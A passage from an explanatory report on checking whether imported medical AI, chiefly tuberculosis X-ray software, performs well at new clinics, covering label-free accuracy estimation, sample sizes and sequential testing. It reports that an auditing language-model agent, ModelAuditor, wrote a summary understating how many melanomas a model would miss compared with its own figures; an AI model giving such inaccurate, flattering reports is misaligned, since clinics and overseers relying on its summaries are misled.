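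Neither precaution helps if the confirmed cases are a biased sample. From a set of user-rated conversations, Kawano and colleagues sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others. Larger samples only narrowed the intervals around the wrong answer and did not remove the bias. A tuberculosis programme that tests only people above the threshold has the opposite bias, since the cases the software missed are left off the map.

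### A registry in American hospitals

No health model seems to have a reliability map in routine use that forecasts how it will perform at sites that have not yet installed it. The closest is Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology's (2026) registry for imaging software. It collects each model's outputs and details of the patient and scan, and lets a hospital compare its results with national figures for the same use. According to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, the registry can also help trace a change in performance to a particular scanner or imaging protocol. When that article appeared, four health systems were fully live on the registry and dozens more were preparing to join.

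Assess-AI gets its diagnoses from radiologists' reports, which a language model reads and turns into labels. This is cheap, but it wouldn't work in a clinic that wants the software because it has no radiologist. Radiologists who have seen the software's answer may also be more inclined to agree with it, so their reports may not be an independent check. The registry covers conditions such as bleeding in the brain and clots in the lung, with no mention of tuberculosis.

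### The countries with no results

Every method so far needs past results from places something like the new one, and very few exist for the poorest countries. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies, covering 209,772 patients, of models that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using. Of the 164 studies that gave a location, 47 were from China and 31 from the United States. About eight were from lower-middle-income countries, and none were from low-income countries.

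The review's search ended in January 2024, and the review excluded 339 otherwise eligible studies because they lacked details about patients or performance, so "none" applies only to well-reported studies of finished products. Researchers in Uganda, Rwanda and Mali, all low-income countries, have tested CAD, eye screening and the diarrhoea app, some before that date and some after. But these tests cover only three countries and three diseases. In a newsletter, Evans cites a separate 2024 review in *npj Digital Medicine* by Yang and colleagues, who found one study from a low-income country, Mozambique, among 159.

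In the 171 studies, models were right 82.9% of the time in the country or city where their developers built them and 74.1% elsewhere. Clinicians scored about 77% in the first group of studies and 76% in the second. The models' drop of nearly nine points is a warning, but a ministry can't use it to correct a model's reported accuracy, because the two groups of studies tested different models on different tasks.

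The review's conclusions about poorer countries are more hopeful than its data justify. In lower-middle-income countries, the models scored 76.7% and the clinicians 82.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues take such results as a sign that the models may be about as good as clinicians there and therefore useful. But with about eight studies, a real shortfall of five points could easily fail to reach significance, so the models may be as good as the clinicians or much worse.

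The gap also distorts the prediction interval. If all ten sites in a meta-analysis are well-equipped hospitals, τ measures how much results vary among well-equipped hospitals. The interval may be sound for an eleventh such hospital, but the model's performance at a rural clinic could fall well outside it even if the calculation is correct. Adding ten more hospitals of the same kind would narrow the interval without making it more relevant to the clinic. One careful study at a similar clinic would be more useful, even if it widened the interval.

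Each cell on the map applies to only one version of the software, because an update can change every score, as updates to CAD4TB and Lunit did. The American College of Radiology tells hospitals to keep a list of the versions they use, and a map would need at least that. Results from an old version can still serve as outside evidence about the new one, but with less weight. An analyst might count 100 old cases as ten, for instance, until someone has run the new version on enough confirmed cases to show whether that still gives the old results too much weight.

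## Can accuracy be estimated from local cases without diagnoses?

A clinic with no results from similar sites still has data from its own patients. It collects X-rays and model scores every working day, but confirmed diagnoses come slowly and cost money. In Uganda, the tuberculosis researchers had X-rays from more than 50,000 people but positive sputum tests from only 382. A full WHO threshold study can be too expensive where the disease is rare. If a model's accuracy could be estimated from its scores alone, checking it would cost almost nothing.

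Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate a model's accuracy on local cases that have no diagnoses. They all take information from the health system where the developers built and tested the model and apply it to the local cases.

### Accuracy from confidence

Most models give a probability for each possible answer, and the highest of these is the model's confidence. If a model gives a 10% probability of tuberculosis, its confidence that the person does not have it is 90%. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence over all the local images, so an average of 88% gives a predicted accuracy of 88%.

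Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so their average confidence on local cases overestimates their accuracy. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a number chosen so that its average confidence matches its measured accuracy on data from where it was developed. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on a network that sorts skin lesions into seven types, using seven collections of images from other institutions. Raw average confidence differed from the true accuracy by 20.8 percentage points on average, and the scaled version differed by 11.0.

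A different approach, average thresholded confidence, dates from 2022 and Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on home cases with known diagnoses and measure its accuracy, say 92%.
2. Find the confidence level below which 8% of the home cases fall.
3. Run the model on local images and count how many fall below that same level. If 17% do, the predicted accuracy is 83%.

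The 8% of home cases below the cut-off are not the same 8% that the model got wrong. Suppose that in 1,000 home cases, the model made mistakes on 40 of the 80 below the cut-off and 40 of the 920 above it. At a local clinic, 170 in 1,000 cases fall below the cut-off. If the error rate in each group stayed the same, the model would make about 85 mistakes below the cut-off and 36 above it, and its accuracy would be 88%. The method predicts 83% because it adds one mistake for every extra case below the cut-off.

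That pessimism is often about right, perhaps because networks become more overconfident on unfamiliar images. Garg and colleagues found the estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on standard collections of photographs and text. On the skin lesions, the error was 8.3 points.

### Reweighting for a changed prevalence

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, begin with an imaginary pneumonia model that flags 0.1% of chest X-rays for months and then, one week in January, flags 5%. If the only change is that more people are ill, the flagged share is enough to work out how many:

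prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is one minus specificity. With more than two possible diagnoses, the same calculation uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true diagnosis in the health system it came from. Epidemiologists published the method in 1966, though Lipton and colleagues learned this only after submitting their paper.

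A hypothetical tuberculosis model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 18% of people at its original site, where 10% have the disease. At a new clinic, it flags 34%. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same there, the estimated prevalence is (0.34 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 30%, and the positive predictive value rises from 50% to 79%.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) explains another version that uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers. The analyst guesses a prevalence, adjusts each person's probability to fit it, averages the adjusted probabilities to get a new prevalence, and repeats until the estimate stabilizes.

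These calculations can correct predictive value and calibration, but they assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same as at the home site, so they can't detect that a model has started to miss more cases. Occasionally they give an impossible result, which shows that something besides prevalence has changed. For example, if the clinic's flagged share were 5%, the formula would give a prevalence of −6%.

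### Agreement between models, and temporary diagnoses

Comparing two models' answers can also put an upper limit on their average accuracy. If the models give opposite yes-or-no answers on 20% of X-rays, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average accuracy cannot be above 90%. This limit requires no assumptions about the clinic. However, agreement does not show that the models are accurate, because both may be making the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are quite likely if the models were trained on the same images.

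Baek and colleagues found in 2022 that when networks' accuracy in a new setting is linearly related to their accuracy in the original setting, the agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line. An analyst can therefore fit the line from agreement alone and use it to estimate accuracy in the new setting. But this requires several networks trained for the same task, and a clinic has usually bought only one.

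SUDO, short for pseudo-label discrepancy, uses temporary diagnoses. Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*, describe it in five steps:

1. Run the model on the local cases.
2. Sort them into groups by score, often ten.
3. Take cases from one group and temporarily call them all healthy. Add an equal number of home cases known to be sick.
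4. Train a small classifier to tell the two sets apart.
5. Test that classifier on other home cases with known diagnoses. Then repeat the last three steps, calling the local cases sick and adding healthy home cases.

If the group is mostly healthy, the first classifier will have learned something true and will do well, and the second will do badly. A large gap in their performance suggests that nearly everyone in the group has the same diagnosis. A gap near zero suggests a mixture, meaning the model's scores in that range do not separate the sick from the healthy.

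Each method needs something from the developer, and each needs something to stay the same between home and the clinic.

| Method | What the developer must supply | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Calibrated probabilities | How often the model is right at a given confidence |
| Thresholded confidence | One cut-off | The match between low confidence and mistakes |
| Prevalence reweighting | Sensitivity and specificity, or the confusion matrix | Both of those figures |
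| Agreement | Several networks for the same task | The link between agreement and accuracy |
| SUDO | Images with diagnoses | Roughly how sick and healthy people look |

### Two clinics with the same X-rays

Suppose clinics A and B each screen 1,000 people for tuberculosis. The two sets of X-rays are identical, so the model gives them the same scores, flagging 100 people and clearing 900 at each clinic. But some people with tuberculosis have normal-looking X-rays, and clinic B has more of them, perhaps because more of its patients have advanced HIV.

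| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people who have tuberculosis | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Cleared people who have tuberculosis | 2 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| Sensitivity | 97% | 75% |

Any calculation that uses only the images and scores must give the same answer for both clinics, so it will be wrong for at least one of them. Neither more images nor a better formula would help.

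Garg and colleagues prove the general result. Accuracy is a sum over all possible images:

accuracy = Σ P(image) × P(the true diagnosis matches the model's answer, given that image)

A model's accuracy at a clinic depends on the mix of X-rays taken there and on how often people with a given X-ray are ill. Local images without diagnoses are enough to estimate the first, but the second requires diagnoses or an assumption. Garg and colleagues show that if the known facts and the assumptions allow more than one value for the second, no method can determine the accuracy of every model.

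The two usual assumptions can disagree badly. One is covariate shift, where a given X-ray carries the same chance of disease everywhere. The other is prevalence shift, where only the number of sick people changes. Both are possible explanations for the clinic that flagged 34% of people:

| Among 1,000 people | Same X-ray, same chance of disease | Same disease, same look |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis | 178 | 300 |
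| Flagged, with tuberculosis | 170 | 270 |
| Missed | 8 | 30 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 79% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 90% |

(The first column is simplified, treating all flagged X-rays as one kind and all cleared X-rays as another.)

If scars from past tuberculosis cause the extra shadows, both columns are wrong, because fewer than half of the flagged people may have active disease.

Newer methods still have this problem. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) assumes covariate shift. In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing between the two assumptions by reweighting home cases until their averages match local ones. But their method requires that a single model could do well in both places, and they say that no reweighting method can be expected to work if the places are incompatible. The method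 suits tables of measurements, such as blood tests, and they don't cover images.

### Accuracy to within 3 points, sensitivity to within 16

Li and colleagues published the broadest recent test of this approach, using a free tool called MOVAL. Its main improvement is to set the correction separately for each answer the model can give. A network trained on thousands of harmless moles and few melanomas may be overconfident about one and underconfident about the other, and a single correction can make the overall accuracy estimate right while making the estimate for each worse. The tool also averages several confidence measures. On the seven outside skin-lesion collections, its estimates differed from the true accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points. An estimate that close could help a clinic choose between a model that is 90% accurate and one that is 70% accurate.

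It did much worse on the figures that matter most in screening. This table gives its average error over three classification tasks, one on skin lesions and two on everyday photographs.

| Quantity estimated | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.1 |
| AUC (on a scale of 0 to 100) | 8.1 |
| Sensitivity | 15.8 |
| Positive predictive value | 24.1 |

One of the photograph tasks had 100 categories, many of them rare in training, which probably inflates the errors in the last two rows. On the task with ten categories, the error for sensitivity was still 9.5 points.

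The clinics with identical X-rays help explain the gap. To estimate sensitivity, the tool adds up the model's probabilities for the people it flagged and divides by the total for everyone. Say the flagged people's probabilities add up to 60, and the model gives each of the 900 cleared people a 1% chance of tuberculosis, which adds up to 9. The estimated sensitivity is then 60 ÷ 69, or 87%, at both clinics. But the true rate of tuberculosis among cleared people was 0.2% at clinic A and 2.2% at clinic B, so the true sensitivity was 97% at A and 75% at B. The same difference hardly changes accuracy, because accuracy depends mostly on healthy people when a disease is rare. With a prevalence of 1%, a model that cleared everyone would be 99% accurate.

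The MOVAL tests also show how misleading simulated changes can be. One model outlines stroke damage on brain scans. When the researchers altered scans artificially, the tool estimated to within 2.1 points how well the model's outlines matched the experts'. On real scans from 12 other scanners, the tool's error was 25.5 points. The gap was much smaller for prostate and heart scans, so the problem may be specific to this model or to stroke damage, but nobody could have predicted it from the simulations.

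Li and colleagues also chose different combinations of confidence measures for different tasks, so a clinic with a new task would not know which to pick. They advise using the tool when the scanner or site has changed but the patients come from similar regions, with similar demographics and patterns of disease. An imported model in a low-resource health system rarely meets that condition.

### Picking the best of six models

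Sometimes a buyer only needs to know which of several models will do best. This is easier than estimating each model's accuracy, since estimates that are all 15 points too high still put the models in the right order.

Kiyasseh and colleagues used SUDO to compare two skin-cancer models on 656 images from Stanford. The models had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.92 on their developers' data, but only 0.56 and 0.67 on the Stanford images. SUDO ranked them correctly, with summary scores of 0.62 and 0.86. These scores are not AUCs, so the 0.86 does not mean the second model was accurate. A clinic that had only the ranking might have installed the better model even though it performed poorly.

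Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), a team in Argentina, tested SUDO on chest X-rays in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*. They ranked six general-purpose image models, five of them built for medicine, by how well each would detect pneumonia in PadChest, a large Spanish collection. The home data came from three American collections in turn. In one version of the test, they used home diagnoses to train a small classifier on top of each model, and in the other they used the models as they were. They compared SUDO's ranking with the true one, and did the same for a much simpler method, ranking the models by their AUC on the home data.

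| Home data | Rank correlation, SUDO | Rank correlation, home AUC |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, with added classifier | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| NIH, with added classifier | 0.943 | 0.829 |
| CheXpert, with added classifier | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| MIMIC-CXR, models as they were | 0.714 | 0.943 |
| NIH, models as they were | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| CheXpert, models as they were | 0.943 | 0.886 |

(The SUDO figures use ten score groups.)

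A rank correlation of 1 means the order is perfect. With six models, 0.943 means that two adjacent models are swapped and the rest are ranked correctly. That is a good result, but ranking by home AUC did better in three of the six comparisons, worse in two and equally well in one.

Larrea and colleagues argue that SUDO is more useful where diagnoses are scarce. When they cut the NIH test set to 100 cases, SUDO's correlation was 0.911, compared with 0.749 for home AUC. But the roughly 3,800 NIH images they used for training kept their diagnoses, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen at a hospital that had only 100 diagnoses in all.

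The experiment also used information that a clinic would lack. Larrea and colleagues selected PadChest images so that pneumonia was as common as in the home data, which required knowing which patients had pneumonia. They say the method does not require this step, but a test without it would be more convincing. They covered one disease and one destination, and all their images came from American and Spanish hospitals, although they recommend the method for resource-constrained settings. Neither Li and colleagues nor Kiyasseh and colleagues report a test on data from a low-income country.

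### When the home hospital tested only some patients

All of these methods rely on home diagnoses, and those may be a biased sample too, because hospitals test the patients they are worried about. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for this and for a change in patients at the same time. Each home patient with a known outcome gets a weight:

weight = (how common such patients are at the new site ÷ how common they are at home) × (1 ÷ the chance that home staff tested them)

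Suppose people over 70 make up 10% of patients at the home site and 30% at the new hospital, and home staff tested one in five of them. Each tested person over 70 then counts 15 times (3 × 5), because the group's share is three times as large at the new hospital and each tested person represents five patients. The weighted average of the model's errors is the estimate for the new hospital. Large weights make this average unstable, so Ulichney and Coston first predict the model's error for each kind of patient, average those predictions over the new hospital's patients, and use the weights only to correct errors in the predictions.

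They tested the method on records from American intensive care units, using a model trained at one hospital and applied at three others whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. They first simulated the outcomes so that the truth was known. Their estimate had less bias than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems, but at one hospital the results were too uncertain to tell which method had the smallest typical error. They then used real laboratory results, such as a blood marker of heart failure. Their estimates often differed from the simpler ones, but nobody could say which were right because the untested patients had no results.

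The estimate rests on four assumptions. The recorded facts must explain which patients the staff tested, and a given patient must have the same chance of disease at both hospitals. Every kind of patient must have had some chance of being tested at the original hospital, and no kind can be vastly more common at the new one. When Ulichney and Coston deliberately broke either of the first two assumptions, every method became biased, including theirs.

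Tuberculosis screening often violates the third assumption. The Ugandan researchers tested nobody with a score below 0.1, so those people had no chance of a test, and calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero. Even a few random tests among low scorers would make the calculation possible. The first assumption is also hard to satisfy. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* that the decision to order a test reflects training, policy and insurance as well as the patient's condition. For example, a nurse may order a sputum test because a man looks thin, but never record that he looked thin.

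### Simulating the new scanner

Developers can also alter diagnosed images from the home site to look as if they came from the new site. The diagnoses still apply because the patients haven't changed, so developers can measure sensitivity directly. However, the alterations may not resemble the changes that will occur in images at the new site.

Simple changes to a model's original images often don't predict how its performance will change on images from another machine. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia networks on PadChest X-rays from one make of machine and tested them on X-rays from another. They compared the real change in performance with the change after blurring the first machine's images or altering their brightness, contrast or sharpness. The best of these simple changes had a correlation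 of 0.30 with the real change. They also trained a generator to redraw each patient's X-ray as if the other machine had taken it, which gave a correlation of 0.93.

That figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. It comes from 18 results, nine for each direction of the move between machines. Performance fell in one direction and rose in the other, and the test on generated images predicted this correctly, which is enough to produce a high correlation. The paper also reports Kendall's τ, which measures how many pairs of results are in the right order. Its value of 0.49 means about three-quarters of them are. The results suggest that every pair from opposite directions was in the right order. If so, the test ranked networks facing the same new machine no better than chance, even though it predicted whether their performance would fall.

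For networks grading breast density on mammograms, the correlation was 0.69. The generated images predicted the direction of the change in 96% of cases but underestimated its size, especially for the Senograph 2000D machine. The generator must also be trained on many images from the new machine, although these don't need diagnoses. A manufacturer could collect them more easily than a district clinic.

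ModelAuditor, which Kuhn and Buettner (2025) describe in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, is much cheaper. A user tells a language model where the software will be used, and the language model picks suitable performance measures and simulated changes from a list of 22, runs the tests and writes a report. An audit takes five to ten minutes on a laptop and costs about US$0.50. Kuhn and Buettner told ModelAuditor that a prize-winning melanoma model would be used with smartphones in rural clinics. In its tests, a modest change in brightness cut the melanoma model's sensitivity from 59% to 47%, and the model also did worse when the lesion took up less of the frame.

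The report's summary said the model would miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting. The report's own figures show that it would miss more than half, and that it missed 41% before anyone changed the brightness. The summary would have misled a clinic that read nothing else, so someone needs to check the numbers.

Kuhn and Buettner then tried the model on a different collection of skin photographs, with uneven lighting and off-centre lesions, and its AUC fell by more than 15%. This fits the audit's warnings, but it doesn't show that brightness or framing caused the fall, and the audit had not predicted its size. Retraining models with the changes recommended in the audits did recover 15% to 25% of the performance lost at new sites. A list of things to check is good value at 50 cents, but a clean audit doesn't show that a model will work at a new site. Kuhn and Buettner say that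 simulated changes can never be exhaustive. Changing the brightness of images, for example, can't show how a model will perform when patients have a different mix of diseases.

### What images and scores are good for

Local data without diagnoses are much more useful for detecting changes than for measuring accuracy. Poor image quality is the easiest problem to find, because staff can count the photographs that the software rejects and those they have to retake.

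Unfamiliar equipment is nearly as easy to detect. X-ray files usually record the make of the machine, so a clinic can often compare it with the developer's list. Where the file doesn't help, a network can measure how far each image lies from the training images. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, add a distance check to thresholded confidence, so that high confidence about an image far from the training images does not raise the estimated accuracy. The model may still get a distant image right, but a clinic where half the images are distant has good reason to stop and test the model.

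A jump in the referral rate shows up within days. If a model should flag 18% of patients, the share flagged among 200 will normally fall between about 13% and 23%, so a rate of 34% would be unmistakable. The Manila team used referral rates in a similar way to choose a starting threshold.

Missed cases barely affect the referral rate when a disease is rare. If 2% of people have tuberculosis and a model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% while its specificity stays at 90%, the referral rate drops from 11.6% to 11.0%. A programme would need to screen more than 20,000 people to detect that drop reliably. A fall in prevalence from 2% to 1.25%, with sensitivity still at 90%, would produce the same drop.

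Li and colleagues recommend checking some cases by hand, or collecting more diagnoses, if the estimated performance falls below what the programme requires, if the confidence measures disagree strongly, or if the apparent prevalence has changed a lot. These conditions are sensible, but none would be met if clinic B's X-rays looked just like the ones at home. The clinic would go on missing a quarter of its tuberculosis patients until somebody tested people with clear X-rays.

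## How many local cases with confirmed diagnoses are enough?

To find out how many sick people a model misses, a clinic has to test some of its patients regardless of the score the model gives them. The number of tests needed depends mostly on how rare the disease is.

### From margin of error to number of tests

Sensitivity is a proportion, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) when n people have the disease. Setting 1.96 standard errors, the usual figure for 95% confidence, equal to the margin of error d gives

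n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

For a sensitivity of 90%, give or take five percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or 138 people with the disease, which is the WHO toolkit's minimum for tuberculosis software. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, divide n by prevalence to get the total number of people, including those without the disease.

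| Margin of error | Confirmed cases | People tested at 20% prevalence | People tested at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | 175 | 1,750 |
| ±5 points | 138 | 690 | 6,900 |
| ±3 points | 384 | 1,920 | 19,200 |

Specificity comes almost free, because 6,900 tests at 2% prevalence would measure a specificity of 90% to within 0.7 points. (The 250-person comparison of eye-screening products in northern India could be so small because retinopathy affected 27% of the eyes.)

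Whittle and colleagues generally suggest a 95% interval no more than ten points wide, or at most five points either side of the estimate. The full width is easy to confuse with the margin on each side. *Sample size*, an online course chapter, aims for an interval ten points wide around a sensitivity of 85% and arrives at 49 cases. But its formula treats the ten points as the margin on each side, so 49 cases would give an interval 20 points wide. An interval ten points wide needs 196 cases.

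The formula also fails when sensitivity is close to 100%, as Whittle and colleagues warn. One of their examples is a model that should catch 98.8% of COVID-19 patients who deteriorate in hospital. The formula gives a sample size of 42 patients, about 19 of whom would deteriorate. The most likely result is that the model catches all 19, but an exact calculation then gives an interval from 82% to 100%, much wider than the target.

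### Why 100 cases may not be enough

Models that report a probability also need a calibration check. An older rule of thumb, from *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), is to include at least 100 people with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. The rule came from testing six published models on repeated samples from a large dataset.

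In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) consider such rules a starting point at best. They simulated 100 studies of the same COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients, and made its predictions correct by design. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk still ranged from zero to about 30% across the studies.

The recommended method is to calculate the sample size separately for each measure of performance and use the largest. Free software can do these calculations. For this model, 347 patients would be enough for the AUC and 423 for the ratio of observed to predicted cases. The calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough, needs 949 patients, 408 of whom would deteriorate. Narrowing the slope's confidence interval from a width of 0.3 to 0.2 would raise the total to 2,137.

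These totals are this low because 43% of the patients deteriorate. At 2% prevalence, estimating the ratio of observed to predicted cases with the same relative precision would take about 15,600 people. A tuberculosis programme can often do without this estimate, since it acts only on whether a score is above the threshold. But the diarrhoea app shows a nurse the chance that a child's illness is viral, so its calibration matters.

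Many researchers don't calculate how many cases their study needs. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of radiology AI, found that only 5% of the studies it covered explicitly mentioned this calculation, called a power analysis.

### Testing more people near the threshold

A programme that already has X-rays and scores can run fewer tests by using the scores to choose whom to test. For example, a programme that has screened 10,000 people could sort them into three score bands, test a random sample from each, and weight each positive result by the number of people in the band that each tested person represents.

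| Score band | People | Tested | Positive | Weight | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 1,200 | 400 | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Just below it | 1,000 | 1,000 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Far below it | 7,800 | 1,560 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,960 | 76 | | 200 |

The estimated sensitivity is 180 ÷ 200, or 90%. Without the weights it would be 60 ÷ 76, or 79%, because the programme tested a larger share of the people just below the threshold than of those above it.

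The margin of error is about six points. Testing people at random would take about 4,900 tests to get the same margin, so using the bands saves about 40% of the tests, or roughly US$25,000 at US$13 a test.

The saving isn't larger because precision depends mainly on how many missed cases the programme finds. In a random sample of 138 cases, the model would miss about 14, and the other 124 add little precision. Sampling by band avoids many tests on people the model flagged, but staff must still find about a dozen people it missed. The estimate also depends heavily on how many positives are found in the lowest band. It would be 92% with none and 86% with three.

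Every band needs some tests, including the lowest, which the Ugandan study left out.

Active testing goes further by giving each person their own chance of being tested. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) show that testing is most efficient when this chance is proportional to the model's typical error for similar people. For a well-calibrated probability p, this error is √(p(1 − p)). Someone with a 50% probability of tuberculosis would then be 3.6 times as likely to be tested as someone with a 2% probability, and 22 times as likely as someone with a 0.05% probability.

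This rule works best for estimating an average, such as prevalence. It is riskier for finding missed cases, because when the model is confidently wrong, the rule directs tests away from its mistakes. Ma and Candès call the approach brittle when the model's uncertainty estimates are poor (*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, 2026). The standard version in their experiments blends the rule equally with random sampling, and that much random sampling seems the minimum for a clinic using an imported model.

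### 29 out of 29

A clinic may only need evidence that a model's sensitivity is above some minimum, say 90%, rather than an estimate accurate to within five points.

A model with a sensitivity of exactly 90% has a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of catching 29 cases in a row. So if a model catches all 29, the clinic can conclude with 95% confidence that the model's sensitivity is above 90%. This takes about a fifth as many cases as the 138.

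But good models usually fail this test. A model with a true sensitivity of 95% has a 23% chance of passing (0.95²⁹). Allowing some misses lets more good models pass, but the test then needs more cases to screen out bad models equally well.

| Confirmed cases | Misses allowed | 90% model passes | 95% model passes | 98% model passes | People tested at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 5% | 23% | 56% | 1,450 |
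| 61 | 2 | 5% | 41% | 88% | 3,050 |
| 103 | 5 | 5% | 59% | 98% | 5,150 |
| 180 | 11 | 5% | 81% | Over 99% | 9,000 |

A clinic needs more cases to give a model with 95% sensitivity an 80% chance of passing a local test than to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points.

At ten sputum tests a day, a small clinic where 2% of patients have tuberculosis would need about seven months and US$19,000 of tests to find 29 cases. A clinic where 20% have it would need about three weeks and US$1,900. If either clinic rejected any model that missed one of the 29 cases, it would reject a model with 95% sensitivity about three times out of four. A single miss is therefore very weak evidence that a model is bad.

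The clinic also cannot repeat the test until the model passes, because a 90% model has a 21% chance of passing at least one of five attempts.

### Ten cases and two misses

Public health workers have used tests like these for decades. They call the method lot quality assurance sampling, and factories used it to accept or reject batches of goods. *Sample size determination in health studies*, a 1991 WHO manual by Lwanga and Lemeshow, applies the 61-case rule to a school of 2,500 pupils. If no more than two of 61 randomly chosen children have malaria parasites, a health worker can be 95% confident that no more than 10% of all the pupils do.

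In another of their examples, a city wants to find districts where vaccination coverage is 50% or less, and its target is 90%. Staff check ten children in each district and send help if more than two are not fully vaccinated. Ten children are enough because 50% and 90% are so far apart.

A clinic could use the same rule for a model, passing it if it misses no more than two of ten confirmed cases. A model with 90% sensitivity would pass 93% of the time, compared with 38% for a model with 70% sensitivity and 5% for one with 50%. Ten cases are therefore enough to catch a very poor model, but not to reliably separate a good model from a mediocre one. The pneumonia model trained in Guangzhou detected 6% of cases in Bangladesh and none in Vietnam at its original threshold, so it would almost certainly have failed in both countries. The model tested in Nigeria, which had a sensitivity of 48%, would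 have failed 96% of the time.

The clinic should also include some people without the disease. The British COVID-19 model caught 91% of cases in Ho Chi Minh City, so it would probably have passed a test using only confirmed cases, even though it also flagged 86% of patients without COVID-19.

A vaccination survey needs only ten children for a sample of ten, because every child has a vaccination status to check, but finding ten tuberculosis cases takes about 500 sputum tests at 2% prevalence. Random selection also matters. Patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another, and Lwanga and Lemeshow suggest that a survey sampling people in clusters might need twice as many as a simple random sample for the same precision.

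### Stopping early

Staff running a fixed test of 180 cases would have to continue even if the model missed six of the first ten. A sequential test lets them stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the model. The best-known version is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War.

Suppose a clinic wants to tell a 95% model from a 90% one. After each confirmed case, staff update a running total of the evidence:

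- If the model caught the case, they add ln(0.95 ÷ 0.90), or 0.054.
- If it missed the case, they add ln(0.05 ÷ 0.10), or −0.693.
- The model passes if the total reaches 2.77 and fails if it falls to −1.56.

Under these limits, a model that catches 90% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing, and one that catches 95% has at least roughly an 80% chance. A model can pass after 52 cases if it catches them all, and each miss raises that number by about 14. It fails if it misses three of the first 12 cases or four of the first 26.

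By a rough calculation, the sequential test needs an average of 125 cases for a 95% model and 80 for a 90% one, compared with 180 in the fixed design. A model that misses half of all cases usually fails the test after about six cases. The strongest reason to use a sequential test is that staff find out about a dangerous model before many patients have depended on it.

The clinic must set the limits for stopping before it starts. If it checks a test designed for a fixed number of cases after every case, and stops when the result looks good, a bad model gets extra chances to pass. Diagnostic results also have to arrive fairly quickly, and a sputum culture can take weeks.

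### Correcting the model's own estimate

Chest X-rays without diagnoses can still help once a clinic has a few cases with them. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give its simplest form:

estimate = average prediction without diagnoses + average of (truth − prediction) with diagnoses

Suppose a clinic has 5,000 undiagnosed X-rays on which a model's average confidence is 88%. Staff confirm the diagnoses of another 200 people chosen at random. The model's average confidence on those 200 is 87%, but it is right about only 82% of them. It is overconfident by five percentage points, so its estimated accuracy for the clinic is 83%. The 200 tests alone would have given a lower estimate, 82%, because those X-rays happened to be slightly harder than average.

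Very poor predictions can make this estimate less precise than the tests alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that multiplies every prediction by a number λ:

estimate = λ × average prediction without diagnoses + average of (truth − λ × prediction) with diagnoses

When λ is zero, the estimate uses only the tests, not the predictions. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are biased.

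With plenty of undiagnosed cases and the best λ, the number of tests needed falls to 1 − r² of the number needed without the model, where r is the correlation between prediction and truth. A clinic measuring prevalence with a model that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would need 47% as many tests if 20% of people have the disease, but 88% as many if 2% do. The model therefore reduces testing much less for the rarer disease, for which tests are hardest to afford. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for planning the number of tests from a model's sensitivity and specificity.

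The method can also estimate sensitivity, but it probably reduces the number of confirmed diagnoses needed by less, because the model's predictions are wrong for the people it misses. A second model or a radiologist's quick reading might be more informative about them.

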